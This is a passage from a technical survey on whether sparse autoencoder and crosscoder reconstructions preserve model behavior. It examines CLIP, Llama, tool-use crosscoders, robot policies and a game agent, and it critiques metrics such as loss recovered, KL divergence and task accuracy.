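A common improvement to transcoders, the skip connection, adds a matrix that maps the MLP's input directly to its output, so the sparse features don't have to represent the linear part of the computation. McDougall and colleagues found that skip connections lowered FVU for both ordinary and cross-layer transcoders. Transcoders with skip connections also needed fewer features to account for a given share of the influence in an attribution graph for one prompt. Neither result measures how often the fully replaced model makes the same prediction as the original. The skip matrix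 is also not sparse, so no short list of features explains the computation that passes through it.

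## Reconstructions that leave the task loss unchanged or lower it

Most of the splices described so far make a model's predictions worse, but in a few experiments the loss stays the same or falls when a reconstruction replaces the original activation. An unchanged loss may only mean that the damage doesn't affect the loss, and a lower loss means that the spliced model no longer behaves like the original.

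### A loss that stays at 6.762

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the part of CLIP that processes images. It has one token for each of 49 image patches and a class token that summarizes the whole image. CLIP's output comes from the class token alone. These results are for SAEs trained on all the tokens:

| SAE | Explained variance | Original loss | Loss with SAE | Loss after zeroing | Loss recovered |
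|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, residual stream, layer 2 | 0.68 | 6.762 | 6.762 | 6.908 | 100% |
| TopK, residual stream, layer 9 | 0.83 | 6.762 | 6.762 | 6.908 | 100% |
| L1, MLP output, layer 0 | 0.89 | 3.412 | 3.501 | 4.339 | 90.4% |
| L1, MLP output, layer 1 | 0.82 | 3.414 | 4.521 | 16.305 | 91.4% |
| L1, MLP output, layer 5 | 0.98 | 3.407 | 3.410 | 5.139 | 99.9% |

With the TopK SAEs, the loss was 6.762 at all eleven layers listed, with or without the splice. Every SAE scored 100%, even though the reconstructions missed 17% to 32% of the variance.

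The paper gives no formula for this loss, but the numbers reveal a lot about it. The loss after zeroing, 6.908, is ln 1000, which is what a model would get by giving each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes the same probability. The original model's 6.762 is barely better than that, although CLIP is good at classifying ImageNet photos. The likely reason is a missing scale factor. CLIP computes the cosine similarity cⱼ between the image's vector and the vector for each class name j, and the loss is

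loss = ln Σⱼ exp(s × cⱼ) − s × c for the correct class

CLIP normally uses a scale s of about 100. With s = 1 and 1,000 classes, the loss must lie between 4.91 and 8.91, because cosine similarities range from −1 to 1. A loss of 6.762 would then mean that the correct class scores about 0.146 above the others. The MLP results must use a larger scale, since 3.41 and 16.3 are outside that range.

A loss with s = 1 can stay almost unchanged when a splice makes CLIP misclassify images. Suppose there are two classes, and two images each score 0.30 for the right class and 0.29 for the wrong one. A splice then changes the right class's score to 0.32 for the first image and 0.28 for the second, so CLIP gets the second image wrong. With s = 1, the average loss is 0.688 before and after because the two changes almost cancel. With s = 100, it rises from 0.31 to 0.68.

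Insensitivity may not be the whole explanation. Another column in the TopK table, apparently the similarity between CLIP's final outputs with and without the SAE, is 1.0 at every layer. The reconstructions had no effect if that value is exact, but they changed the outputs a little if it is rounded from something like 0.96.

Patches reconstructed after layer 1 can still affect the output, because ten more layers of attention can carry information from them to the class token. Although no attention follows the last layer, the SAEs also reconstruct the class token, so a poor reconstruction should change the output even there. The unchanged or lower loss therefore can't be explained by saying that patches don't affect the output.

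The evaluation may have added the reconstruction error back, which would leave the model unchanged. In a separate test on photos of celebrities, Joseph and colleagues removed random SAE features and got the original accuracy, 92.78%, at most layers. That would be surprising if they had discarded the error in that test. Whatever the cause, the 100% scores are not evidence that these SAEs preserve CLIP's behavior. Measuring classification accuracy, or the loss at CLIP's usual scale, would be a much better test.

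### Class tokens and patches

The MLP reconstructions damage the model, but loss recovered ranks that damage poorly. The splice at layer 1 raised the loss about twelve times as much as the one at layer 0 and still scored slightly higher, because the score is relative to zeroing the layer, and zeroing layer 1 is much more destructive. The best score in the table, 99.9%, comes from an SAE with about 1,841 active features per token. CLIP's activations have only 768 entries, so 768 independent directions are enough to reconstruct any of them exactly, and a near-perfect reconstruction that uses more features than that isn't sparse.

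Image patches seem to need many more features than text tokens do. In the residual stream, the L1 SAEs used 300 to 700 features per patch, compared with 20 to 50 per token for published GPT-2 SAEs. Patches near the center of the image used the most. The class token used few features in early layers and many more from about layers 6 and 7 onward. This makes sense because the class token starts out the same for every image and gradually collects information about the image being processed.

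An SAE trained on all tokens can therefore have a low average FVU while reconstructing the most important token badly. Suppose its FVU is 0.10 on each of the 49 patches and 0.60 on the class token, and all tokens have equal variance. The average is (49 × 0.10 + 0.60) / 50 = 0.11, barely above the FVU of the patches alone, even though CLIP's output depends on the poorly reconstructed class token.

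Training on the class token alone avoids this problem. *CLIP Sparse Autoencoder Checkpoint* describes a published SAE for the class token at layer 11 and lists an explained variance of 0.84 with 64 active features. The all-token SAE for the same layer had 0.78 with the same number of active features. The two figures cover different tokens, so they don't show which SAE reconstructs the class token better. The description doesn't give the loss or accuracy with the SAE spliced in.

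Interventions provide better evidence that vision features matter. CLIP can mistake a photo of one object for another if someone writes the second object's name on it. Joseph and colleagues selected last-layer features that were more active when writing was added to an image, along with features that point in similar directions. Setting these 495 features to zero, out of 49,152, raised accuracy on three sets of such images from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos fell by 0.7 percentage points. Because the edit was at the last layer, only the changes to the class token could have affected the output.

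Edits to patches can also influence other tasks, for which earlier layers worked best. For celebrity photos, removing features associated with blond hair at layers 7 and 8 raised accuracy on the worst-classified group from 77.8% to 81.1%. For birds pasted onto misleading backgrounds, editing layer 2 worked best, but raised this accuracy only from 22.4% to 24.6%. These gains show that some features affect classification, but not that the full reconstruction preserves it.

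Results for one vision model may also not generalize to another. In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng trained 60 SAEs on activations from five vision models of the same size, using the same ImageNet photos. The SAEs' scores depended mostly on the vision model, and different measures of quality could give conflicting results.

### When the spliced model does better

In some vision models, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction lowers the loss, as SAEs for CLIP's class token have done on ImageNet. A plausible cause is that CLIP was trained on a much larger and more varied collection of images, so its activations contain details that ImageNet's labels don't require. An SAE trained only on ImageNet drops many of these details, which lowers the loss if they were making the wrong class more likely for some images. If so, the same SAE should raise the loss on a broader range of images.

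In CLIP experiments by Chatzoudis and colleagues, the best of the reconstruction-based variants slightly beat the original model on CIFAR-100, but all of them did much worse on Tiny-ImageNet. An improvement on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has removed something generally useless.

The researchers behind *ScopeSAE* found a similar improvement in language models. Instead of working at one fixed layer, they chose a layer separately for each token. For each candidate layer, they computed

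score = g · x

where x is the activation and g is the gradient of the next token's log-probability with respect to x. The score estimates how much that log-probability would fall if x were zero. They picked the layer with the highest score, trained a single TopK SAE on the activations they had picked, and wrote each reconstruction back to the layer its activation came from.

These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with k = 64. The second row is a variant that favors layers whose scores are stable from batch to batch:

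| SAE | Change in loss | Normalized error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer chosen for each token | −0.20 | 0.24 | 495 |
| Layer chosen partly for stability | −0.005 | 0.24 | 523 |
| Ordinary TopK SAE at layer 11 | +0.10 | 0.13 | 109 |

The main version had a loss recovered of 1.03, above the supposedly perfect score of 1. But its reconstructions were much less accurate than the ordinary SAE's, and its outputs were much further from the original model's. The KL values seem to be totals for 512-token passages, which would make them about 0.97 per token for the main version and 0.21 for the ordinary SAE.

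The variant in the second row is the clearest example of why the loss alone is unreliable. It had the largest KL divergence of the three SAEs, even though its loss change of −0.005 would normally suggest almost perfect preservation. A large change in the output can leave the average loss nearly unchanged if improvements on some tokens offset harm on others.

Splicing in the main version lowered the loss by 0.438 on tokens where the original model's top guess was correct and raised it by 0.144 where that guess was wrong. So the spliced model seems more confident in guesses the original model was already making. The paper attributes the high KL divergence to this sharpening, but sharpening alone would usually produce a smaller value. For example, raising the correct token's probability from 50% to 77.5% lowers its loss by 0.44, but the KL divergence is only 0.18 if the other tokens keep their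 relative probabilities.

A useful comparison would be to multiply all the original model's output scores by a constant slightly above 1, which also makes the model more confident but doesn't involve an SAE. If that lowers the loss by a similar amount, we can learn little about the dictionary from the improvement.

### Tests of the explanation

According to *ScopeSAE*, the SAE removes parts of the activation that are irrelevant to the prediction. To test this, the researchers split each reconstruction error into a part along the gradient g and a part perpendicular to it, then added each part back separately:

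- With the reconstruction alone, the loss was 3.778.
- Adding the part along the gradient lowered it to 3.667.
- Adding the perpendicular part raised it to 4.108.

Adding both parts would restore the original activation and return the loss to about 3.98. Using two or four prediction-related directions instead of one did not change the sign of the effect.

Adding back the part of the discarded error perpendicular to the gradient raised the loss by 0.33. This is good evidence that most of the error was hurting the predictions, but weaker evidence that it was irrelevant to them, because restoring irrelevant directions would not have raised the loss. A small step perpendicular to the gradient has almost no effect on the loss, so the error must be too large for the gradient to predict its effect accurately. The perpendicular part is also nearly the whole error, since it can point in 2,047 of the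 activation's 2,048 dimensions. The test therefore nearly repeats the original finding that discarding the error lowers the loss.

In another test, the decoder-only KL finetune described earlier lowered KL divergence from 495 to 98. The improvement disappeared, and the loss rose to 0.07 above the original model's. The paper concludes that the improvement depends on directions the SAE learned from its unusual training data. But this finetune would have removed the improvement whatever its cause, because it trains the model to match the original's output, and a model that matches it exactly has the same loss.

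The method uses the correct next token to choose the layer, which could leak the answer. When the researchers used the model's own top guess instead, the loss still fell by 0.206. This mostly answers the concern, but a subtler leak is possible. The researchers compute the scores in a single backward pass. If that pass adds up the predictions at every position, the layer chosen for one token also depends on later text, which includes the correct answer. Scoring each position separately would rule this out.

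Ordinary SAEs trained at each of the model's 16 layers all raised the loss, by 0.070 to 0.389. Choosing among these SAEs with the same scoring rule still raised it by 0.081, so the choice of layer can't produce the improvement by itself. The improvement must depend at least partly on training one dictionary on activations from many layers.

That leaves two explanations. The dictionary may learn better features because the chosen activations matter most for the prediction, as the paper argues, or mixing layers may be enough on its own. For example, a shared dictionary might make an early activation look slightly more like a late one, which could make the model's prediction settle sooner. The stability-based variant failed, which suggests that the selection rule matters. Training a shared SAE on randomly chosen layers would distinguish between the two explanations more directly.

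The loss also fell in three other models, by 0.12 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.29 in Qwen2.5-7B and 1.15 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The last drop is so large that the original model was probably doing unusually badly on the test text. All four models were trained to follow instructions, but the test text came from ordinary web pages, so the reconstructions could be lowering the loss partly by undoing some of that training. This can't be the full explanation, because ordinary SAEs trained on the same text didn't lower the loss. Repeating the test on models without instruction training would show whether it contributes.

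### Better tool calls from a reconstruction

Reconstructions can improve a model in ways other than lowering its loss. Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) found in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* that reconstructions made a model better at calling tools, which are outside programs a model can use by writing a request in a fixed format.

One study trained 48 crosscoders, which are SAEs for two models at once. A crosscoder encodes both models' activations as one list of features and has a separate decoder for each model. The two models were Qwen2.5-3B and a copy that had learned to call tools through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The crosscoders differed in dictionary size, sparsity level and design, and the researchers tested each on 100 prompts.

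All 48 crosscoders improved the tool-trained model, raising the share of responses that counted as correct from 19% to 50.1% on average. A crosscoder's training error was almost unrelated to the size of the gain (correlation 0.08, 95% confidence interval −0.21 to 0.36).

This correlation is a bad sign for faithfulness. A perfect reconstruction would leave the model at 19%, so the gain has to disappear as the error approaches zero, but it did not clearly shrink within the range of errors tested. None of these crosscoders seems close to reproducing the original model's behavior, and training error doesn't show which is closest.

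Shportko and colleagues suggest that the TopK step acts as a regularizer, removing noise and keeping the features that matter most for calling tools. They present this as a plausible interpretation and have some evidence for it. In crosscoders that reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model, penalizing the reserved features reduced the average gain from 34.8 to 25.8 points, so features specific to the tool-trained model seem to contribute to the improvement.

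But the same experiments also support a different explanation, that the reconstruction strengthens tool-related directions instead of removing noise. Half of the crosscoders' training examples were about tool use, so the dictionaries were likely to represent it well. The original Qwen2.5-3B also improved, from 0% to 6.8%, although it had never had the tool training. In a separate experiment, amplifying a single feature raised the tool-trained model's score by 65 points. That edit only added to the original activation, so a large improvement doesn't require removing noise. Training the crosscoders on web text alone would help distinguish between these explanations.

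The scoring may also explain part of the gain. A response counted as correct if it named any tool listed in the prompt, whether or not that tool was the best one. The researchers also cut responses off after 200 tokens, so if the original model often wrote a long explanation first, a splice could raise its score just by making it name a tool sooner. A longer limit and stricter scoring would show how much of the gain is real.

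### Whether an improvement is unfaithful

For researchers who want to explain the original model, an improvement is as much of a problem as a decline. The tool-trained model failed on 81 of 100 prompts, and they can't use a version that fails on only 50 to explain the other 31 failures, which may be the ones they want to understand. Scores that treat higher as better hide this problem. In the earlier example of the faithfulness formula for circuits, where the full model scored 4.5, a circuit that scored 5.3 would have a faithfulness of 1.2, which looks excellent but is as far from the original model's 1.0 as 0.8 is.

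The counterargument is that an activation contains much more than one task needs. Some of the excess may serve other tasks, and some may interfere with this one. If the model does the task better with a few features than with the full activation, those features could explain more clearly how it succeeds. On this view, the discarded error explains why the model sometimes fails.

This argument is reasonable, but a better score isn't enough to support it, because a reconstruction could also improve the score by adding something the original model wasn't using. The features also have to affect the original model's behavior. The single-feature experiment on tool use meets this requirement because it changed the original activation and kept the reconstruction error. It shows that the feature can make the model call tools, though not that the model's ordinary tool calls depend on it. Removing the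 feature from the original model and checking whether those calls disappear would test that.

The steering tests in *ScopeSAE* are harder to interpret because they write back an edited reconstruction and discard the error. Amplifying features associated with helpful replies produced a better reply than the original model's in 62.5% of comparisons, and suppressing them did so in 35.0%. With features from the ordinary TopK SAE, the rates were 26% for amplifying and 34% for suppressing. *ScopeSAE* interprets this as a sign that the TopK features are worse. But replies would also get worse in both directions if discarding the error had damaged the model, and only a run with the unedited reconstruction could rule that out.

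## Small errors in robot and game-playing policies

Most tests of language-model SAEs score predictions on a fixed text. If the spliced model predicts one word badly, its next prediction still starts from the correct text. A robot policy's mistake affects its later inputs, because every movement changes what the camera shows next. Researchers also usually score each rollout, one complete attempt at a task, as a success or a failure, so a single mistake can make the whole attempt count as a failure.

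A policy can correct small errors before they accumulate. If a robot's arm is slightly too far to the left, the policy can move it right at the next step. But a policy trained to copy successful demonstrations has few examples of recovery to learn from, and Grant and colleagues list this among the likely reasons robot policies are so sensitive to edits.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* tests how the duration of a disturbance affects success. The researchers turned off one feature in π0.5's movement-generating stack, keeping the reconstruction error, and used only starting positions from which the untouched policy had succeeded. Success was 83.9% when they turned the feature off for about the last 10 steps, 71.1% for the last 30 and 16.7% for the whole rollout. When they turned it off for 30 steps earlier in the rollout, success was 58.3%. An early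 disturbance leaves more time for its effects to build up, but the researchers had also chosen the earlier period in which the feature was most active, so timing may not fully explain the difference.

### Discrete actions in OpenVLA

OpenVLA, a robot policy with seven billion parameters, outputs each action as seven tokens, one for each number in the movement command. For each number, it scores 256 bins and picks the one with the highest score. It generates the tokens in order, so a wrong choice for the first number can affect the other six.

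Grant and colleagues trained SAEs for OpenVLA with an R² of 0.87 to 0.96. With the reconstructions spliced in, the robot failed every task at every layer except the last. Jin and colleagues, who wrote the event-grounded paper, got much the same result with SAEs that were mostly more accurate:

| Spliced layer | Explained variance | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.0% |
| 0 | 0.911 | 0.0% |
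| 16 | 0.999 | 0.0% |
| 24 | 0.998 | 0.2% |
| 31 (last) | 0.995 | 34.8% |

Both groups attribute the problem to the bins. A small reconstruction error can change which bin scores highest, and this can happen at any of the seven tokens in each action. Suppose each token is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. All seven are then right only 48% of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48), and the chance of ten correct actions in a row is about 0.06%. For a 100-step rollout to have an even chance of containing no wrong token, each token would have to be right 99.9% of the time.

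This arithmetic exaggerates the danger in one respect, because a wrong bin doesn't always produce a bad movement. If 256 equal bins cover the range from −1 to 1, each is only about 0.008 wide, so choosing a neighboring bin barely changes the movement. If the same bin still scores highest despite the error, the action doesn't change at all. Serious failures happen when a distant bin outscores the right one. If the bin for closing the gripper scores 2.0 and the bin for opening it scores 1.9, an error of 0.2 can reverse the action.

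The failures that Jin and colleagues observed seem to come from one error repeating, rather than many independent errors adding up. The spliced policy typically started choosing movements close to zero and got stuck. Because the arm stayed still, the camera image stayed the same, and the policy had no new information that could change its choice.

Explained variance does not predict these failures. The SAE at layer 16 missed only 0.1% of the variance, yet every rollout failed. A few extreme activations may have inflated its explained variance, as they do in other models. Only about 3% of its 32,768 features were ever active, which would fit with most of the variance being easy to capture. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* describes SAEs trained on OpenVLA's layer 20 without two tokens that have unusually long vectors. On one group of tasks, the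 SAE missed 19.5% of the variance. The two papers' SAEs also differ in other ways, so the long vectors may account for only part of the gap.

### The continuous version

OpenVLA-OFT, the successor to OpenVLA, outputs continuous numbers instead of bins. Grant and colleagues write that this change "enables SAE intervention at 99.2% success", but they don't name the layer or the tasks. The untouched policy has the same success rate on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. In their full comparison, the average success rate with per-token SAEs was 86.6% on that group and 80.1% over all layers and tasks. The 99.2% figure is therefore at best the result for a favorable layer, and it may be the untouched policy's score reported by mistake, so the 80.1% average is the better figure to use.

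That is still far above zero. Both models have seven billion parameters, so Grant and colleagues conclude that the format of the actions, rather than model size, determines whether SAEs work. As further evidence, they found that the average activations in layers 1 to 15 were almost identical when both models received the same images, with cosine similarities above 0.999. SAEs at those layers therefore had similar activations to reconstruct, although averages can hide differences between tokens. The different outcomes probably come from how the rest of each model turns the activations into movements.

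But that part of the model differs in more than the bins. OpenVLA-OFT predicts all its numbers in one pass, so it never uses a wrong value to predict the next one. It also predicts eight movements at a time, which could carry the arm past a point where the original would get stuck. Testing a policy that uses bins but predicts them all at once would help separate these explanations.

The two models also respond differently to splice depth. The original OpenVLA works at all only when the splice is at the last layer, whereas OpenVLA-OFT's success declines with splices after layer 20. OpenVLA-OFT is therefore another exception to the idea that late splices are safer.

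π0.5 also outputs continuous movements, and Jin and colleagues could splice it with almost no loss. Success was between 95.8% and 97.8% at all eight sites they tested, compared with about 96.5% normally. Grant and colleagues' per-token SAEs cost the same policy about nine points, with the same sparsity of 64 active features. Their SAEs fixed that number for every token and reused the encoder's weights in the decoder, while Jin and colleagues let the number vary between tokens and trained a separate decoder. The untouched success rates differ as well, so the setups weren't identical. Whatever the cause, the nine-point loss isn't an unavoidable cost of running π0.5 on SAE reconstructions.

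### Sparsity and long tasks in π0.5

Grant and colleagues also varied the number of active features, k, in per-token SAEs for two layers of π0.5's movement-generating stack. Each result in this table comes from 30 rollouts:

| Tasks | Untouched | k = 32, layer 5 | k = 32, layer 11 | k = 128, layer 5 | k = 128, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 93.3% | 63.3% | 50.0% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Object | 86.7% | 63.3% | 43.3% | 80.0% | 86.7% |
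| Spatial | 80.0% | 53.3% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Long | 90.0% and 83.3% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 76.7% | 70.0% |

The long tasks had a separate untouched run for each value of k. Across all tasks and both layers, the spliced policy succeeded in 45% of rollouts with k = 32 and 85% with k = 128. The untouched policy succeeded in 86% to 88%, so 128 features preserved nearly all of its success on average. With only 30 rollouts, a single result near 80% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the apparent improvement on the Spatial tasks could easily be chance.

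At k = 32, the splice lowered success much more at layer 11 (to 37%) than at layer 5 (to 54%), but at k = 128 there was almost no difference between the layers. A layer that looks unsuitable for splicing may therefore just need more active features. Raising k didn't solve the problem for mean-pooled SAEs, with which the policy succeeded in 13 of 480 rollouts across both values of k.

The amount of training data seemed to matter less. With k = 64 on the Goal tasks, SAEs trained on a quarter, half or all of the data gave success rates between 78% and 92%, compared with 96% for the unmodified policy.

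At k = 128, success on the long tasks still fell from 83% to 73%. In the larger comparison, at k = 64 and averaged over all 18 layers, splicing lowered π0.5's success rate by 15.7 percentage points on the long tasks, compared with 2.8 on the Spatial tasks, 5.7 on Object and 10.1 on Goal. Accumulating errors would produce this pattern, because a longer task gives the policy more opportunities to fail.

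Task length can't be the only factor, though. OpenVLA-OFT lost 16.7 points on the long tasks but 17.8 on the Goal tasks, which are shorter. The Goal tasks all take place in the same scene, so the policy needs the instruction to identify the task. With an empty instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 12% of Goal rollouts but 96% of Object rollouts, and the Object tasks were also where it lost the fewest points from splicing. Reconstructions might therefore lose some information about the instruction, which would lower success most on tasks that can't be identified from the scene.

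### Dictionaries in new scenes and on new robots

An SAE for a robot policy can stop working almost completely when the policy controls a different robot. Grant and colleagues trained SAEs on X-VLA's activations in LIBERO, then applied them to the same policy's activations when it controlled a different simulated arm, the WidowX. At layer 0, R² fell from 0.99 to 0.34. By the middle of the network it was zero or below, so the SAE did no better than always returning the average activation. SAEs for a small chat model lost far less when they were switched between web text and conversations.

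X-VLA's design may make the problem worse. It uses one shared network for many robots and adds a different set of learned inputs for each source of training data, which could shift the activations as a whole. The R² values measure only reconstruction, but an SAE that can't reconstruct the activations is unlikely to preserve the behavior.

Changes within one environment harm reconstruction much less. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, the share of variance that an OpenVLA SAE missed rose from 19.5% to 22.3% when objects started in new positions. It rose from 19.3% to 24.6% for π0.5's movement-generating stack.

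Even a modest rise could matter in a spliced rollout, because Grant and colleagues trained their SAEs only on successful attempts. If a small error pushes the robot into a situation that never occurs in those attempts, the SAE may reconstruct the next activation less accurately, which could push the robot further off course. Tracking reconstruction error through failed rollouts would show whether this happens.

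### Edits to single features

Robot researchers often want an SAE to find meaningful features, not to run the policy on reconstructions. Jin and colleagues tested both uses. They looked for points where the path of the robot's gripper changes and grouped similar moments, such as grasping or releasing an object. They ranked features by how sharply their activity changed at those moments, then turned off the top features one at a time while keeping the reconstruction error.

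In OpenVLA's last layer, turning off one of these features lowered success by 19.2 percentage points on average, while turning off a random active feature had almost no effect. In π0.5's vision-language stack, removing top-ranked features lowered success by at most 2.8 points on average, whichever ranking method was used. In its movement-generating stack, removing a top-ranked feature lowered success by 81 to 96 points, compared with 1 to 23 for a random feature.

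That stack works almost perfectly on SAE reconstructions, but a splice can succeed even if the features don't control separate parts of the behavior. It only requires the active features to add up to roughly the right activation. Most of the top features seem to take part in movements that many tasks share. In a gentler test at layer 11, weakening a feature linked to an event in one task lowered success by 24.0 points on that task and by 26.9 points on another.

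The SAE's contribution is also unclear. In another test on π0.5, the researchers reduced a feature's activity by 40% and compared this with equally large changes along directions they had found without an SAE. The success rate was 99.0% with no edit, 89.0% with a random direction, 79.5% with a direction from principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, and 77.0% with the SAE feature. Editing the SAE feature therefore lowered success by only 2.5 percentage points more than principal component analysis, a much simpler method.

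Success rates can also miss changes in behavior. Amplifying one π0.5 feature by half made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 centimeters higher, but it still completed all 30 attempts. A spliced policy could likewise keep its success rate while moving differently from the original.

### Detecting failures

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* covers reconstruction and feature edits but not spliced rollouts. Its method, MIND, uses the SAE features to raise an alarm when a rollout is going wrong, without changing the policy. Each feature the alarm uses has a name, such as "gripper closing next", that must fit at least 90% of the moments when the feature is active.

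On π0.5, the alarm had an AUROC of 0.991, which is the probability that it scores a random failed attempt as more suspicious than a random successful one. An alarm based on the full activations did practically as well, at 0.988, even though the SAEs missed about a fifth to a quarter of the variance at the one layer for which the paper gives figures. Detecting a failed attempt to grasp a bowl may not require the information that the policy needs for precise movements.

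Jin and colleagues found a larger loss when predicting success from features averaged over a whole OpenVLA rollout. Accuracy, weighted equally between successes and failures, was 79% to 93% with SAE features and 89% to 98% with the original activations. The two papers use different SAEs and methods, and MIND also tracks how long each feature has been active. Without this tracking, MIND's AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.13 on two groups of OpenVLA tasks.

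MIND's feature edits give stronger evidence that the policy uses some of these features. The researchers held one feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded value while OpenVLA controlled the robot. For 12 of 14 movement features, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Other features and random directions raised it by no more than eight percentage points.

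In π0.5, the same kind of edit moved the arm along the right axis but in the wrong direction. Strengthening a feature named for movement along +x reduced such movements from 36% of steps to 6%. The feature was active at the right moments, but its name was misleading about its effect. Directions the researchers found with labeled data had the same problem, which suggests that it comes from how π0.5 represents its decisions rather than from the SAE.

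### A game with hidden rules

Game-playing agents also affect their own later inputs, but in a simple game it's much easier to know which concepts an agent needs. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a small transformer that sorts nine objects into four buckets. One of two hidden rules determines which bucket accepts each shape. Circles, for example, go in bucket 0 under one rule and bucket 1 under the other. The agent has to try a move and switch to the other rule if the game rejects it.

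The SAE's training loss has a term for the agent's actions:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + β‖z‖₁ + 0.1 × ‖G(z) − ℓ‖²

Here h is the agent's activation, ĥ is its reconstruction, z is the list of feature values and ℓ is the agent's list of scores for the possible actions. G is a linear map trained along with the SAE. The last term encourages features that predict the agent's actions.

Unlike end-to-end training, this loss doesn't test the reconstruction in the model's later layers. G predicts the actions directly from the features, so the prediction could be perfect even if splicing in ĥ made the agent choose badly. Tan and colleagues analyzed saved activations after the games, so they didn't test splices or feature edits.

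The researchers checked whether features matched the chosen shape and bucket. For each of these eight concepts, they selected the features that were right at least 80% of the times they were active. On average, at least one selected feature was active in 89% of the decisions where the concept was present. For buckets this figure was 100%, but when any of a bucket's selected features was active, the agent had chosen that bucket only 51% of the time. Each feature makes few mistakes, but different features make different ones, so the mistakes add up across the group.

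The good features for buckets also come partly from the training, because the last term of the loss rewards features that predict the agent's actions, and every action includes choosing a bucket. Training the same SAE without that term would show how much of the match comes from the agent's own representation. It would also be easy to splice the reconstruction into the agent and count rejected moves. The rules disagree about every shape, so an ideal agent makes at most one wrong move per board, and any more than that would show how much the reconstruction had disrupted its play.

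## How to measure behavioral faithfulness

The same SAE can score almost perfectly on one measure of behavioral faithfulness and poorly on another. Some measures are so easy to pass that almost any working SAE does, while others detect changes that don't affect the model's average loss.

### Loss recovered and the compute-equivalent score

Loss recovered puts a splice on a scale from 0, as bad as setting the activation to zero, to 1, no damage. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0, which rises to 3.3 with the SAE and to 10 when the activation is zero. Then

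loss recovered = (10 − 3.3) / (10 − 3.0) ≈ 0.96

If a reconstruction raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.3, and zeroing the residual stream raises it to 10, the reconstruction scores 96% on loss recovered. Yet the model's typical probability for the correct token has fallen by about a quarter, from 5.0% to 3.7%. The score is high because zeroing the residual stream removes nearly all the information the model uses to predict the next token. The resulting loss of 10 is close to the 10.8 a model would get by guessing at random from 50,000 tokens, so even a reconstruction that raised the loss to 4.0 would score 86%.

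Gao and colleagues (2024) point out this weakness in loss recovered. Their 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4 had a loss recovered of 98.2%, but using it raised the model's loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. They consider the comparison with training compute the more natural measure.

To compute it, researchers fit a curve of loss against training compute for models of the same family, then find the point where the curve reaches the spliced model's loss. Suppose the curve is

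loss = 1.7 + C^(−0.1)

where C is the share of the full compute. The full model has a loss of 2.70, and a spliced loss of 2.96 corresponds to C = 0.1. With an exponent of −0.05, a loss of 2.82 would already correspond to C = 0.1, so the same "10%" can stand for quite different rises in loss. The score also requires a family of models trained with different amounts of compute, which most researchers don't have. And it still rests on average loss alone. A spliced model and a less trained model can have the same loss and make different mistakes.

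### Delta loss and KL divergence

Delta loss avoids the choice of baseline by reporting the rise itself, 0.3 in the first example. But cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. Suppose the text is "The capital of Australia is", and two SAEs lead to these predictions:

| | Canberra | Sydney | Paris | Rise in loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
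| Original model | 60% | 30% | 10% | – | – |
| Splice A | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Splice B | 50% | 5% | 45% | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Both splices raise the loss by the same amount and keep Canberra as the most likely token, so delta loss and top-token agreement are the same for both. KL divergence is about 25 times as high for splice B, which replaces a plausible wrong answer with an absurd one.

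Improvements on some tokens also offset declines on others in delta loss, but not in KL divergence. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, a splice at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B raised the average loss by 0.92 bits, while the average absolute change in the correct token's log-probability was 1.40 bits. Part of the difference may come from the smoothing in that paper's loss, which softens large changes.

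KL can also understate important changes in behavior. In its usual form, it weights each token by the original model's probability, so it rises only slightly when a splice makes a very unlikely token somewhat likely. If the original model gives a token 0.1% and the spliced model gives it 5%, the KL divergence is only about 0.05 when the other tokens keep their relative probabilities. That fiftyfold increase in the token's probability could matter a great deal to a researcher worried about rare harmful outputs.

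It's also hard to know what counts as a low KL. One point of comparison is the KL caused by noise of the same length as the SAE's error. Other measures can help, but they don't always agree with KL. In Llama-3-8B, KL was slightly lower with a splice at layer 24 than at layer 28, but the model spliced at layer 24 chose the original's top token less often (46.6% compared with 49.6%).

### Task accuracy and generated text

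Task accuracy is easier to interpret than KL divergence, but it reflects only changes that turn a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse. On PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama-3-8B scored 80.4% normally and 76.2% with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction spliced in at either layer 28 or layer 30, although the KL divergence was almost three times as high at layer 28 as at layer 30.

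Benchmark accuracy can't show whether splicing in an SAE preserved a model's behavior if the model was already guessing. GPT-2 small scored 51.0% on WinoGrande, where guessing scores 50%, and 51.7% with an SAE spliced in. With an SAE, Gemma-2B fell from 61.9% to 55.5% on the same test, which erased more than half of its margin over guessing, although its loss rose by only 0.47 bits.

Two models can have the same accuracy but give different answers. If each gets 70 of 100 questions right, there could be up to 60 questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Comparing their answers question by question would reveal this.

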